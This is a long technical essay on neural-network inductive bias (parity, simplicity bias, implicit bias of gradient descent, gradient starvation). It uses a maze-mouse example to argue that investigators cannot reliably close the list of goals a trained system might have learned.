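Parity over a whole string is also the standard example of a function that transformers can represent but have great trouble learning. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin trace the trouble to sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of digits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Parity has an average sensitivity of n over all strings of length n, because flipping any digit changes the answer. The average grows in proportion to √n for "are most of the digits ones?", and the sensitivity is always 1 for "is the first digit a 1?"

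In 2022, Chiang and Cholak built by hand a transformer that computes parity, but they found that gradient descent could not in practice reach such a solution. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), nobody knows whether a single-layer transformer can represent parity at all.

Hahn and Rofin looked at what surrounds a solution in the space of possible weights. Let T(w, x) be the output of a transformer with weights w on the string x. Change the weights by a random amount Δ of fixed size ρ, and measure

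L = the average of (T(w + Δ, x) − T(w, x))², over all strings x of length n and all directions of Δ.

If L is large, a small change to the weights makes a large difference to the output. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to n, and its layers are wide enough, L stays well above zero on very long strings, however small ρ is. For parity, with the two answers coded as +1 and −1, L approaches 1 in wide transformers, which is the average error of a system that always answers 0. Almost all transformers with weights close to those of one that computes parity therefore compute something else, so a procedure that works by small improvements has little to guide it there.

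Their experiments fit this account. In transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 digits, L rose steadily with length for parity but hardly at all for the less sensitive functions. Even so, 39 runs learned parity at a length of 25 digits, and the loss fell suddenly just as L jumped. Hahn and Rofin note that their theorem covers only encoder transformers in the limit of very long strings, and that it describes the loss around a solution, not the course of training.

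More recent experiments confirm that training can fall far short of what a network can represent. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the performance of small transformers on 19 tasks. Two of the theories class 17 of the tasks as easy, though for one theory this means only that it does not rule them out. The trained transformers coped with just 8 of those 17 as the inputs grew longer. On parity they could not fit even the training data, which suggests that the problem was optimization rather than representation. The same kind of network did learn sparse parity, which depends on only a few fixed digits.

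A result from Kövér and colleagues looks closer to supporting premise 2. They prove that, for long enough strings, the weights that compute parity take up zero volume in the space of possible transformer weights, so weights drawn at random would have zero probability of computing parity at every length.

But their theorem also applies to sparse parity and to "is the first digit a 1?", and training finds both. Kövér and colleagues report that transformers reliably learn the first-digit function at moderate lengths, and Altabaa and colleagues' transformers still computed sparse parity on strings much longer than those they were trained on. The zero probability applies to random weights and unlimited length, whereas a system in actual use has trained weights and inputs of limited length.

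Whether parity is reachable also depends on conditions that developers can change:

- Architecture: recurrent networks, an older design that reads a string one digit at a time and carries a memory forward, learn parity easily, according to Hahn and Rofin.
- Starting weights: Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that ordinary networks learn full parity efficiently if each starting weight takes one of two opposite values at random. Adding enough Gaussian noise to those values prevents it.
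- Data: transformers learn parity well if the training examples include the running answer after each digit. Hahn and Rofin found that L then stayed low even for strings of about 300 digits.
- Budget: in the networks that *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines, no false minimum of the kind it studies blocks the way to parity. Gradient descent still cannot learn the class of parity functions in a polynomial number of steps.

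Someone who excluded a goal on grounds like these would have to show again that the exclusion holds after any such change. A more serious problem is that the exclusions remove the wrong goals. "Fetch the cheese if the maze has an even number of open squares, and otherwise go to the corner" resembles parity, and an investigator might have good reason to leave it off a list for a transformer. But most of the rivals that make lists incomplete are strange for reasons other than sensitivity to every detail of the maze. Whether the cheese lies top right, for example, depends on only a few features, much as the first-digit function depends on one digit.

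### What a preference leaves off the list

Most of what researchers know about inductive bias concerns what training favours. In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin generated random functions on strings of 10 binary digits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and used them to predict the outputs for the rest. The resulting functions had a lower average sensitivity than the originals, and the difference was greatest when the training set was smallest. Many functions fitted the training data, and training favoured less sensitive ones.

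Designers have reasons to want a preference among functions rather than a restriction on which functions are possible. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2020 paper by Wilson and Izmailov, who distinguish a network's support, the functions to which it gives nonzero probability, from how it distributes probability among those functions. Wilson and Izmailov recommend a large support, so that the network can represent anything its designers think possible. A network built this way will have a long list of possible functions.

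A toy model of evolution from *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates what a preference can achieve. Each creature in a very large population computes a fixed function that maps any whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. Every day, all the creatures receive the same number as input, and only those that output that number survive. If the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, about 2.9 × 10²⁰ different functions pass all three tests.

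If the population began with equal shares of every possible function, only one survivor in 19 will pass the test on the fourth day. This is no better than chance, because the first three tests did not select for how functions handle other numbers. The survivors will do better only if functions such as "return the same number" were common at the start. If that function was a thousand times as common at the start as some other function that passed, it is still a thousand times as common after the tests.

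Goals that fit the training data equally well keep their odds in the same way, as the intended goal and the catch-all did in the earlier example. For two such goals, A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B).

What matters for a list is therefore the prior weight of the goals that are missing from it:

off-list share = (total prior weight of unlisted goals that fit) / (total prior weight of all goals that fit).

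The weights here are an idealisation, because gradient descent is not Bayesian updating. An investigator who knew how often training reaches each goal could use those frequencies instead, with the same arithmetic.

Suppose an investigator has listed two goals, A with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and B with a weight of 2⁻¹². There are also 500 unlisted goals that fit the data, each with a weight of 2⁻²⁰. In units of 2⁻²⁰, A weighs 1,024, B weighs 256 and the unlisted goals together weigh 500. The unlisted goals therefore have 500/1,780 of the total weight, or about 28%.

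The preference in this example is strong. A is 1,024 times as probable as any unlisted goal, and each unlisted goal has a probability below 0.06%. An investigator who listed every goal with at least a 1% chance would list only A and B, and there would still be more than a one in four chance that the system's goal was not on the list.

Suppose tests then rule out one of the listed goals, but every unlisted goal passes because it produces the same behaviour in those tests as the remaining listed goal.

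| Situation | Weight of listed goals | Weight of unlisted goals | Off-list share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 1,280 | 500 | 28% |
| Only A remains | 1,024 | 500 | 33% |
| Only B remains | 256 | 500 | 66% |

If B is the survivor, the investigator should think it more probable than not that the system has a goal nobody listed.

Approximate closure, which only puts a stated bound on the total probability of the missing goals, would be enough for many practical purposes. The table shows that this bound has to be small relative to the probability of the goal that survives the tests. If the investigator will accept a final error of ε, the unlisted goals together may have at most ε/(1 − ε) times the weight of the surviving goal, which is 1/99 for an error of 1%. If each unlisted goal has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, there can be at most ten of them if A survives, and at most two if B does. Since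 nobody knows beforehand which goal will survive, the bound has to hold for the least probable goal on the list.

A preference for simple goals does not provide such a bound by itself. Suppose a goal's weight halves with each binary digit in its shortest description. The number of possible descriptions doubles with each digit, so the growing number of candidates can offset their shrinking weights. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits, and the 500 unlisted goals in the example would need fewer than one in 2,000 of them. Because the weights cannot total more than 1, some finite list would always leave out less than 1% of the total weight, but this does not show how long that list would have to be.

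Evidence that networks favour simple functions also does not determine how much weight each goal should get. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of prior probabilities can count as a preference for simplicity, given a language in which the most probable items have the shortest descriptions. An investigator would also need to know in which language the functions are simple, how fast the weights fall as descriptions get longer, and how many goals of each length fit the data.

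Researchers could also bound the total share of unlisted goals by training many systems and counting how many end up with one. If that share were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no unlisted goal in 300 independent training runs would be less than 5%, so 300 runs without one would be good evidence that the share is below 1%. This is feasible for a mouse in a maze, because researchers can put the cheese on every square and watch what the mouse does. For a system like Agent-3, 300 full training runs would be extremely expensive, and researchers would have to identify each finished system's goal without relying on the list.

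## How well established the bias towards simple functions is

Researchers have measured how fast a function's weight falls in small neural networks as its complexity rises. There is good evidence that these networks favour simple functions, but the preference seems only about strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity rises.

### From weights to functions

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same function. For example, suppose a network answers "yes" when its final number is positive and "no" when it is negative. Doubling all the weights that feed into that number doubles it without changing its sign, so every answer stays the same.

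Drawing a network's weights at random also draws a function at random, and a function that more weight settings produce will come up more often. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f. It depends on the network's architecture and on how the experimenter draws the weights.

The usual measure of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f in some fixed programming language. A function that always answers yes has a very short program. A function that gives 128 arbitrary answers to 128 inputs probably has no program much shorter than a list of the answers. No procedure can calculate K(f) for every function, so experimenters use proxies, such as how much a compression program can shrink the list of answers.

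### Why a probable function has to be simple

The main theoretical result about P(f) is an upper bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b do not depend on f. If a is 1 and b is 0, a function that needs 20 bits has a probability of at most about one in a million.

The reason comes from data compression. Someone who knows the probability of every function can give the most common ones the shortest code words, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E. A standard scheme needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f, so a function with a probability of 1/1,024 gets a code word of about 10 bits. A program can reconstruct f from this code word and a description of the network and its random weights. K(f) is therefore at most about log₂(1/P(f)) plus the length of that description. Rearranging gives the bound, with a equal to 1 and b equal to that length. Experimenters who use a stand-in for K(f) have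 to estimate a and b.

The argument shows that a probable function must have a short description, but not that every function with a short description is probable. For example, parity can be written in one line of code, yet Kövér and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights has zero probability of computing it at every input length.

The share of probability that falls outside a list depends on the probability of the listed functions as well as the unlisted ones. The bound limits the probability of each unlisted function but guarantees no minimum for the listed ones. Someone could therefore list the simplest functions that fit the data and find that random weights hardly ever produce them.

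For small functions, the constant b can also make the bound useless. A yes-or-no function of seven binary digits has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so its complexity can't be much more than 128 bits. If describing the network takes 200 bits, the upper bound on every such function's probability is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Evidence of a bias among functions of this size has to come from experiments.

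### Random networks and trained networks

There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, yes-or-no functions of seven binary digits. If they were all equally probable, even ten billion random settings of a network's weights would almost certainly produce ten billion different functions. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis sampled small networks that computed functions of this kind, and some functions came up repeatedly. According to the summary of the findings in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), probabilities varied by orders of magnitude, and the evidence supported an exponential relation between a function's probability and its complexity.

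That result concerned untrained networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared how often stochastic gradient descent reaches a function with how often that function appears among random networks that fit the same training data.

The two methods could have produced very different probabilities. If experimenters tell functions apart by the yes-or-no labels they give to 100 test images, 2¹⁰⁰ functions, about 10³⁰, can fit the same training set. Mingard and his co-authors nevertheless found that the probabilities were similar, which suggested that the architecture accounts for most of the bias. Pakman and colleagues caution that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers, that do not directly apply to practical networks.

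Their own experiments tested a related idea, the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up much more space than those that don't. Gradient descent would then find a good solution mostly because good solutions are common. Earlier tests had given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and found that, in many cases, typical networks that fitted the data did as well as trained ones or better.

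Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They used networks in which every weight was either +1 or −1, and an algorithm from statistical physics that estimates, without trying every weight setting, how many have a given accuracy. The table gives the results for their basic network, which had about 76,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 9.

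| Training images | Accuracy of typical random network that fits them | Accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap shrank in most of their comparisons, but for a deeper network it grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 points with 600. Random sampling therefore usually predicted the results of training better when there were more data, but using random weights to estimate a trained network's probabilities would still have produced a substantial error. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and the slowest calculation took 645 hours.

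As the training set grew, the random networks that fitted it clustered more tightly around one level of accuracy, but they did not necessarily cluster around one function, because networks with the same accuracy can make different errors. A network that classifies 75% of 10,000 test images correctly gets 2,500 wrong, and there are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of 2,500 images.

### How the number of complex functions offsets their low weight

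There are 2^K binary programs of length K, so the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose the weight of each one falls as 2^(−K), the fastest fall that the bound requires when a is 1. The total weight of all the functions at level K is then proportional to

2^K × 2^(−K) = 1,

whatever K is. Before any data arrive, every level of complexity has about the same total weight.

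The functions of seven binary digits are an example of what this means for a list. If each level K from 0 to 127 contained 2^K functions, the levels would together contain 2¹²⁸ − 1 functions, all but one of the possible functions. If the levels had equal weight, each would have 1/128 of the total weight.

| Complexity K | Number of functions | Weight of each function | Weight of the whole level |
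|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2⁻¹⁷ | 1/128 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 2⁻⁵⁷ | 1/128 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁷ | 1/128 |

Any given function at level 10 is about 10²⁷ times as probable as any given function at level 100, but random weights are as likely to produce a function at level 100 as one at level 10. A list of every function up to level 20 would have about two million entries and cover only 16% of the total probability.

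The evidence is close to this idealised picture. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn functions with binary inputs and a yes-or-no output. They found a bias towards simple functions that "exactly counteracts" the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. They accurately predicted the results of training with stochastic gradient descent by combining the functions' probabilities under random weights with an estimate of how well the functions fit the data.

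Mingard and colleagues also varied the bias by moving networks between an ordered regime and a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow as they pass through the layers. Moving networks towards the chaotic regime weakened the bias and made them generalize worse.

A steeper bias would make a short list much more plausible. If each extra bit divided a function's weight by four instead of two, each level would have half the total weight of the level below. Levels 0 to 6, which contain 127 functions, would then have more than 99% of the weight. Mingard and colleagues report a much weaker bias, with total weight exactly balanced across levels.

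Training might make the preference for simple functions steeper. Engineers often use weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a connection between small weights and simple functions for transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights. When K(f) is large, the smallest norm with which such a transformer can compute f is proportional to K(f)/log₂K(f), not to K(f) as the title suggests.

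The proof shows that a program can reproduce a network by listing its nonzero weights, and that a network can store a program in the positions of its nonzero weights. Each position in a large table carries many bits, so the network needs fewer nonzero weights than the program has bits, which is where the logarithm comes from.

If training always found the smallest-norm weights that fit the data, it would return one function, or a few tied ones. A closed list would need training to behave roughly this way, but the theorem covers only the best possible solution, and Musat does not show that training reaches it.

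The theorem also gives no reason to expect a steeper fall in probability across all functions. Suppose a function's probability fell exponentially with its smallest norm, as β^(−K/log₂K) for some β greater than 1. The total for level K would be 2^K times this, which increases with K once K is well above β. Complex functions would then have more total probability than simple ones, and Musat points out that such probabilities could not add up to 1 for any β. Drawing each weight independently in infinitely wide networks of this type also doesn't straightforwardly reproduce the preference for short programs, because it gives either almost no networks with small norms or almost only networks that never produce an output.

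### What training data remove

Training data rule out functions that disagree with them, but with 30 of the 128 answers known, 2⁹⁸ functions (about 3 × 10²⁹) still fit. A bias that gives every level of complexity equal weight beforehand can strongly favour a simple function among these.

A preference for simplicity can help a network generalize from limited data. Suppose the 30 answers came from a function of complexity 10, which has a weight of 2⁻¹⁷. An unrelated function matches 30 yes-or-no answers by luck with a probability of about 2⁻³⁰, so all the functions that match by luck have a combined weight of about 2⁻³⁰. The true function outweighs them by about 8,000 to 1. With only 10 answers, the functions that match by luck would outweigh the true one by 128 to 1.

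The estimate leaves out functions that match the data because they copy the true function, f, on those inputs. One example is "answer as f does, except on this input". Specifying one of the 98 unseen inputs takes about 7 bits. If describing the exception takes 3 more, each such function has about 1/1,024 of f's weight, and the 98 together have nearly 10% of it. More data can rule out such a function only by including the input on which it differs from f.

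The mouse's training never includes mazes where the cheese is outside the corner. An exception for those mazes need not be arbitrary or long to describe, since "unless the cheese is outside the corner" covers a huge number of them.

When competing functions do not fit equally well, more data can lead a network to a more complex one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest total description:

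total cost = L(f) + N × d(f),

where L(f) is the number of bits needed to describe the function, N is the number of training examples, and d(f) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a better rule takes 600 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut has the lower cost up to 1,250 examples, and the better rule has the lower cost after that.

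To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was also a clue, though an unreliable one. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In another version, the images had watermarks that predicted the answer better than the shape did, but the network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The networks in that version switched from shape to watermarks when given more data.

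The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. But the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues also estimated L(f) from how quickly a network learned to use each feature, so in their experiments "simple" partly means "easy for this kind of network to learn".

If two functions fit every training example equally well, d(f) is the same for both, and the formula distinguishes them only by L(f). On this theory, whether the network learns to pursue the cheese or the corner would depend entirely on which policy is simpler for it, however many mazes the training included.

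### How a design choice changes the bias

Between layers, a network applies a fixed operation called an activation function to each number it has calculated. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for activation functions that would make networks generalize better on particular tasks.

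A search for new activation functions found almost nothing better than ReLU and its close relatives for classifying images. For tables of data, numerical predictions and tasks such as modular arithmetic, the new activation functions often did much better, and the networks using them learned more complex functions. A single activation function designed for 22 algorithmic tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

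Another of their experiments has the same structure as the cheese and corner example. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and in training both indicated the correct label. A network with ReLU activations relied entirely on the digit, so when only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance. A network trained on the same images with a different activation function relied much more on the photograph.

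The researchers had selected that activation function using extra images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so their choice used information that the ambiguous training set lacked. Even with this function, the network went back to relying mainly on the simpler digit features if training continued long enough.

Someone who knew only that "neural networks prefer simple functions" could not have predicted both results. Premise 1 of the argument for a closed list, that training has a known inductive bias, therefore has to specify the architecture in some detail. Teney and colleagues attribute the simplicity bias to the architecture rather than to stochastic gradient descent, but the large gap Pakman and colleagues found with 30 training images suggests the training method can also matter a good deal, at least when data are scarce.

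### Which language makes a function simple?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program. That difference hardly matters for extremely complex functions, but for functions with only 128 answers it could completely reverse which ones count as simpler. Ebtekar and colleagues note that even the "universal" probabilities built on this measure can be distributed arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length.

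Sterkenburg and colleagues question whether simplicity can explain the success of neural networks, in part because they argue that no fact independent of the encoding determines which individual functions are simple. Counting adjustable numbers does not avoid the problem. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one, α, yet adjusting it can match any pattern of yes-or-no labels on any number of suitably chosen points.

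Older statistical theory has a firmer result, but it is about classes of functions rather than individual ones. If a learner can choose only from a sufficiently limited class, its accuracy on the training data will probably be close to its accuracy on new data from the same source, however complicated the individual functions in the class are.

An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows why the result does not favour a particular function. In arithmetic where numbers wrap around at 19, the functions x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, but the first maps 0 to 0 and the second maps 0 to 9. Each belongs to a class of just 361 functions, so the size of the class gives no reason to choose x. People who find x simpler are relying on an additional preference.

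The older theory does not fit neural networks well, because in practice they can match almost any labels, including Zhang's random ones. Newer explanations therefore point to a property of the individual function that training selects, such as smoothness, small weights or low Kolmogorov complexity, and call it simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no theorem connecting such a property to good generalization, as the older theory does for classes of functions. In their view, the assumption that these functions suit the task is substantial, but the word "simplicity" makes it look like ordinary scientific caution.

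A guarantee in Musat's paper might seem to be a counterexample, but its usefulness depends on the task. If a network of the type it covers fits all its training data, the network's chance of error on a new example is, with high probability, less than roughly the length of its description in bits divided by the number of training examples. A network that takes 500 bits to describe and fits 10,000 examples would have an error rate of about 5% or less. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that similar guarantees are useful only when functions that fit the data also have short descriptions in the chosen language.

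One possible reply is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen defends a principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature and suggests treating it as a basic assumption of inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general metaphysical claim hard to accept. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but we would need independent evidence of that simplicity to use it to explain the success.

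Alternatively, people may make the data simple by deciding what to record, how to classify it and which examples belong together. This explanation is more persuasive for a curated image collection than for text gathered from the internet, which people may have done little more than identify as language.

A more modest reply is to look for the right assumption in each field. Batterman and Woodward argue that real images have a particular statistical structure that deep networks are well suited to discovering. Teney and colleagues' results fit this approach, since they find that the bias of ReLU networks suits images better than it suits many tabular datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues see the approach as something of a retreat from a general theory of learning, and they endorse none of the three replies.

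Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. For someone with a copy of *Hamlet*, "Text of Hamlet" is enough to identify the play, whereas someone without a copy needs a much longer description. This gives a reason for choosing one description language over another, but an investigator would need to know what information a network starts with before deciding which functions are simple for it.

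### Explaining success and limiting outcomes

The critique is a bigger problem for explanations of why the bias helps than for the evidence that networks have one. The architecture and the way of drawing weights determine P(f), the probability of getting the function f, whatever language is used to describe functions. Researchers can therefore find out which functions come up most often without deciding whether those functions are simple.

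Even a complete explanation of why networks generalize well would not narrow the possible outcomes enough to justify a closed list. It would only have to show that training will most likely produce a function that does well on new data. If 10³⁰ functions fit the training data and each gives the right answer on 98% of new inputs, a network that learned any of them would generalize well, but nobody could list them all.

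One way of analysing generalization produces something that resembles a list, but the functions on it change from run to run. Pakman and colleagues describe work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues on a procedure that draws random weights until a network fits the training data. If each draw has a probability p of producing the true function, the procedure needs at most 1/p draws on average. For estimating errors, this is like choosing from about 1/p functions, or about a million if p is 2⁻²⁰. Another run would try different functions, so the number describes how much searching the procedure does and does not identify a fixed set of candidates.

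The standard guarantees also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Even a complete explanation of why networks generalize to such inputs would therefore not show whether training had produced a mouse that seeks the cheese or the corner.

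## Whether the course of training narrows the outcomes

Random sampling shows which functions are common among all possible settings of a network's weights. Gradient descent visits only a tiny fraction of those settings, because it starts at one point and moves downhill. For two simple kinds of model, mathematicians have proved that gradient descent has only one possible result, and exactly what that result is.

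### Two theorems with a unique outcome

Suppose a mouse's network had only two weights, w₁ for the cheese and w₂ for the corner, and used them to estimate the reward for reaching a square:

estimate = w₁ × (cheese signal) + w₂ × (corner signal).

In training, the cheese is always in the corner, so the rewarded square has both signals and every other square has neither. If the cheese signal has a strength of 2, the corner signal has a strength of 1 and the reward is 1, the estimate is right whenever

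2w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. With (0.5, 0), the estimate depends only on the cheese, and with (0, 1), it depends only on the corner.

Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so w₁ always changes by twice as much as w₂. If the weights start at (0, 0), they can only move along the line (2t, t). They fit the data when t is 0.2, at (0.4, 0.2).

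The general theorem covers linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. It applies when the model has more weights than training examples, some choice of weights fits the data perfectly, and the loss is the squared error. Gradient descent with small enough steps then ends at the perfect solution closest to its starting weights. If the weights start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the example, (0.4, 0.2) has a norm of about 0.45, compared with 0.5 for (0.5, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys results of this kind.

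In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a similar theorem for models that give yes-or-no answers. It requires a linear model, training data that the model can classify perfectly, and small enough steps. The loss, like the commonly used logistic loss, must also fall exponentially towards zero as the model's score for the right answer rises. Under these conditions, the ratios between the weights approach those of the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary separating the two answers and the nearest training examples.

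Two of the points in their demonstration show why. The right answer is "yes" for both (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). If the weights are (3, 1), these points score 3 and 5. With an exponential loss, each point's pull on the weights is proportional to e^(−score), so the first point pulls about 7.4 times as hard as the second. It raises the second weight three times as fast as the first weight, which brings the weights closer to equality. When the weights are equal, the two points have equal scores and pull equally hard. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, no finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. As they grow, the starting weights and the points with higher scores lose their influence.

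When their conditions hold, the theorems come close to what premise 2 requires, because they exclude every solution except one. But in the mouse example, that solution takes 80% of its estimate from the cheese and 20% from the corner. A list containing only "cheese" and "corner" would therefore omit the only result that training could produce.

### The same data with a different set-up

The result also depends on the starting weights, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the network's layout. In the table, all four set-ups fit the mouse's training data perfectly.

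| Set-up | w₁ (cheese) | w₂ (corner) | Share of estimate from cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Adam from (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Gradient descent with two weights in a row for each signal, from a tiny start | 0.50 | 0.00 | 100% |

If gradient descent starts at a perfect solution, it stays there, so every perfect solution can be reached from some starting weights. The smallest-norm theorem therefore rules out none of these solutions unless the investigator knows the starting weights.

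Adam, a common optimizer for large networks, divides each weight's steps by the size of that weight's recent gradients. In this example, the division cancels the difference in signal strength, so the two weights change equally. Soudry and colleagues also found that on one simple data set, gradient descent converged to the maximum-margin direction but Adam did not, even after two million passes through the data. They report later work finding that the final direction of AdaGrad, a related optimizer, can depend on the starting point and the step size.

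In the last row, each signal passes through two successive weights, whose product replaces w₁ or w₂. This network can produce the same estimates as the original one. But training such networks from very small weights favours the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which here uses the cheese alone. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar effect in classification, where expressing the same model through different weights changes which maximum-margin solution training approaches.

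Deep networks are not linear, so neither theorem applies to them directly. A weaker theorem covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. If training brings the loss of such a network low enough, the direction of its weights converges to a point that meets some necessary conditions for a maximum margin. Vardi stresses that this point need not have the largest margin even among nearby points. Transformers have skip connections, which carry information past a layer. Networks with these connections do not scale in the way the theorem requires, and Vardi describes their bias as not well understood.

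Even for a single ReLU unit, training can select different solutions from the same set. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, trained one on three examples and varied the strength of the third example. For the three positive strengths they give, the set of perfect solutions stays the same, but the unit's third weight ends near −0.04, −0.11 or −0.21. A fixed ranking of solutions could single out at most one of these. They prove that no formula based on the weights alone can identify the solution training selects for this unit, except formulas that treat all nonzero solutions alike.

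The starting weights and the data still determine the outcome, but premise 1 requires a bias that researchers know, and here they have no general rule for predicting the outcome. An approximate rule still holds, since the final norm is at most twice the smallest possible norm, but infinitely many solutions can lie within that limit.

Plausible rules have also turned out false. Researchers conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on a product of two matrices (in effect, a two-layer linear network) finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, another measure of size. They proved this for some restricted cases, but Vardi and Shamir report that a 2020 paper refuted the general claim.

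Even where the maximum-margin theorem applies, training may stop far from the limiting direction. The distance from that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

### What networks learn first

Deep networks have some weaker regularities. When the starting weights are small, the loss often stays almost flat for a long time, drops suddenly, and then flattens again. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) traces these plateaus to saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. At each saddle, the network computes a function that a smaller network could also compute. As training moves from one saddle to the next, the network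 starts using one or a few more units.

In a two-layer linear network, this happens because the weights for stronger patterns in the data grow faster. Suppose two patterns have strengths of 2 and 1, and the weights for each start at 0.001. Both sets of weights grow exponentially, at rates proportional to the strengths. By the time the first has grown a thousandfold, to 1, the second has grown only by the square root of a thousand, to about 0.03. The loss drops as the network fits the first pattern, then hardly changes until the weights for the second are large enough to fit it too.

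If the two patterns were equally strong, the network would learn them together. Large random starting weights generally remove the plateaus, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that networks with tanh, a common activation function, usually show this behaviour. Their analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training is an open problem.

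*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that in the best direction for leaving the first saddle, at zero, one component of layer ℓ's weights is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. For the sixteenth layer, this guarantees only a factor of two.

Changing the optimizer can reverse the order in which a network learns components. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, which the paper uses to study a newer optimizer called Muon. In two-layer linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest component first. The spectral method learns all components at the same speed, so it finishes the weakest first.

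The order in which a network learns functions rules one out only if training stops before the network reaches it. A developer who stopped at the first plateau would have a network that uses very few units, but even one unit with adjustable weights can compute infinitely many functions. If training continues and the network still makes errors on the training data, it learns the later patterns too.

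### When an early feature blocks a later one

If a feature the network learns early is enough to remove the errors, a later one may never develop. Researchers call this gradient starvation, because the first feature leaves almost no gradient for the others.

The last row of the table is a small example. Suppose the products w₁ and w₂ both start at one millionth. The cheese signal is twice as strong, so by the time w₁ has grown 500,000-fold, w₂ has grown only by the square root of that, about 700-fold, and is still below 0.001. The estimate is now correct, and learning stops. With a logistic loss, learning would continue but slowly, because the gradient of an example's loss with respect to its score is only about 1/75 as large at a score of 5 as at zero.

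*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same pattern in larger networks. The researchers built data sets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature in the trained networks' inputs reduced performance to about chance, while scrambling all the complex features left it perfect. This held for several types of network, including image networks that were modern at the time.

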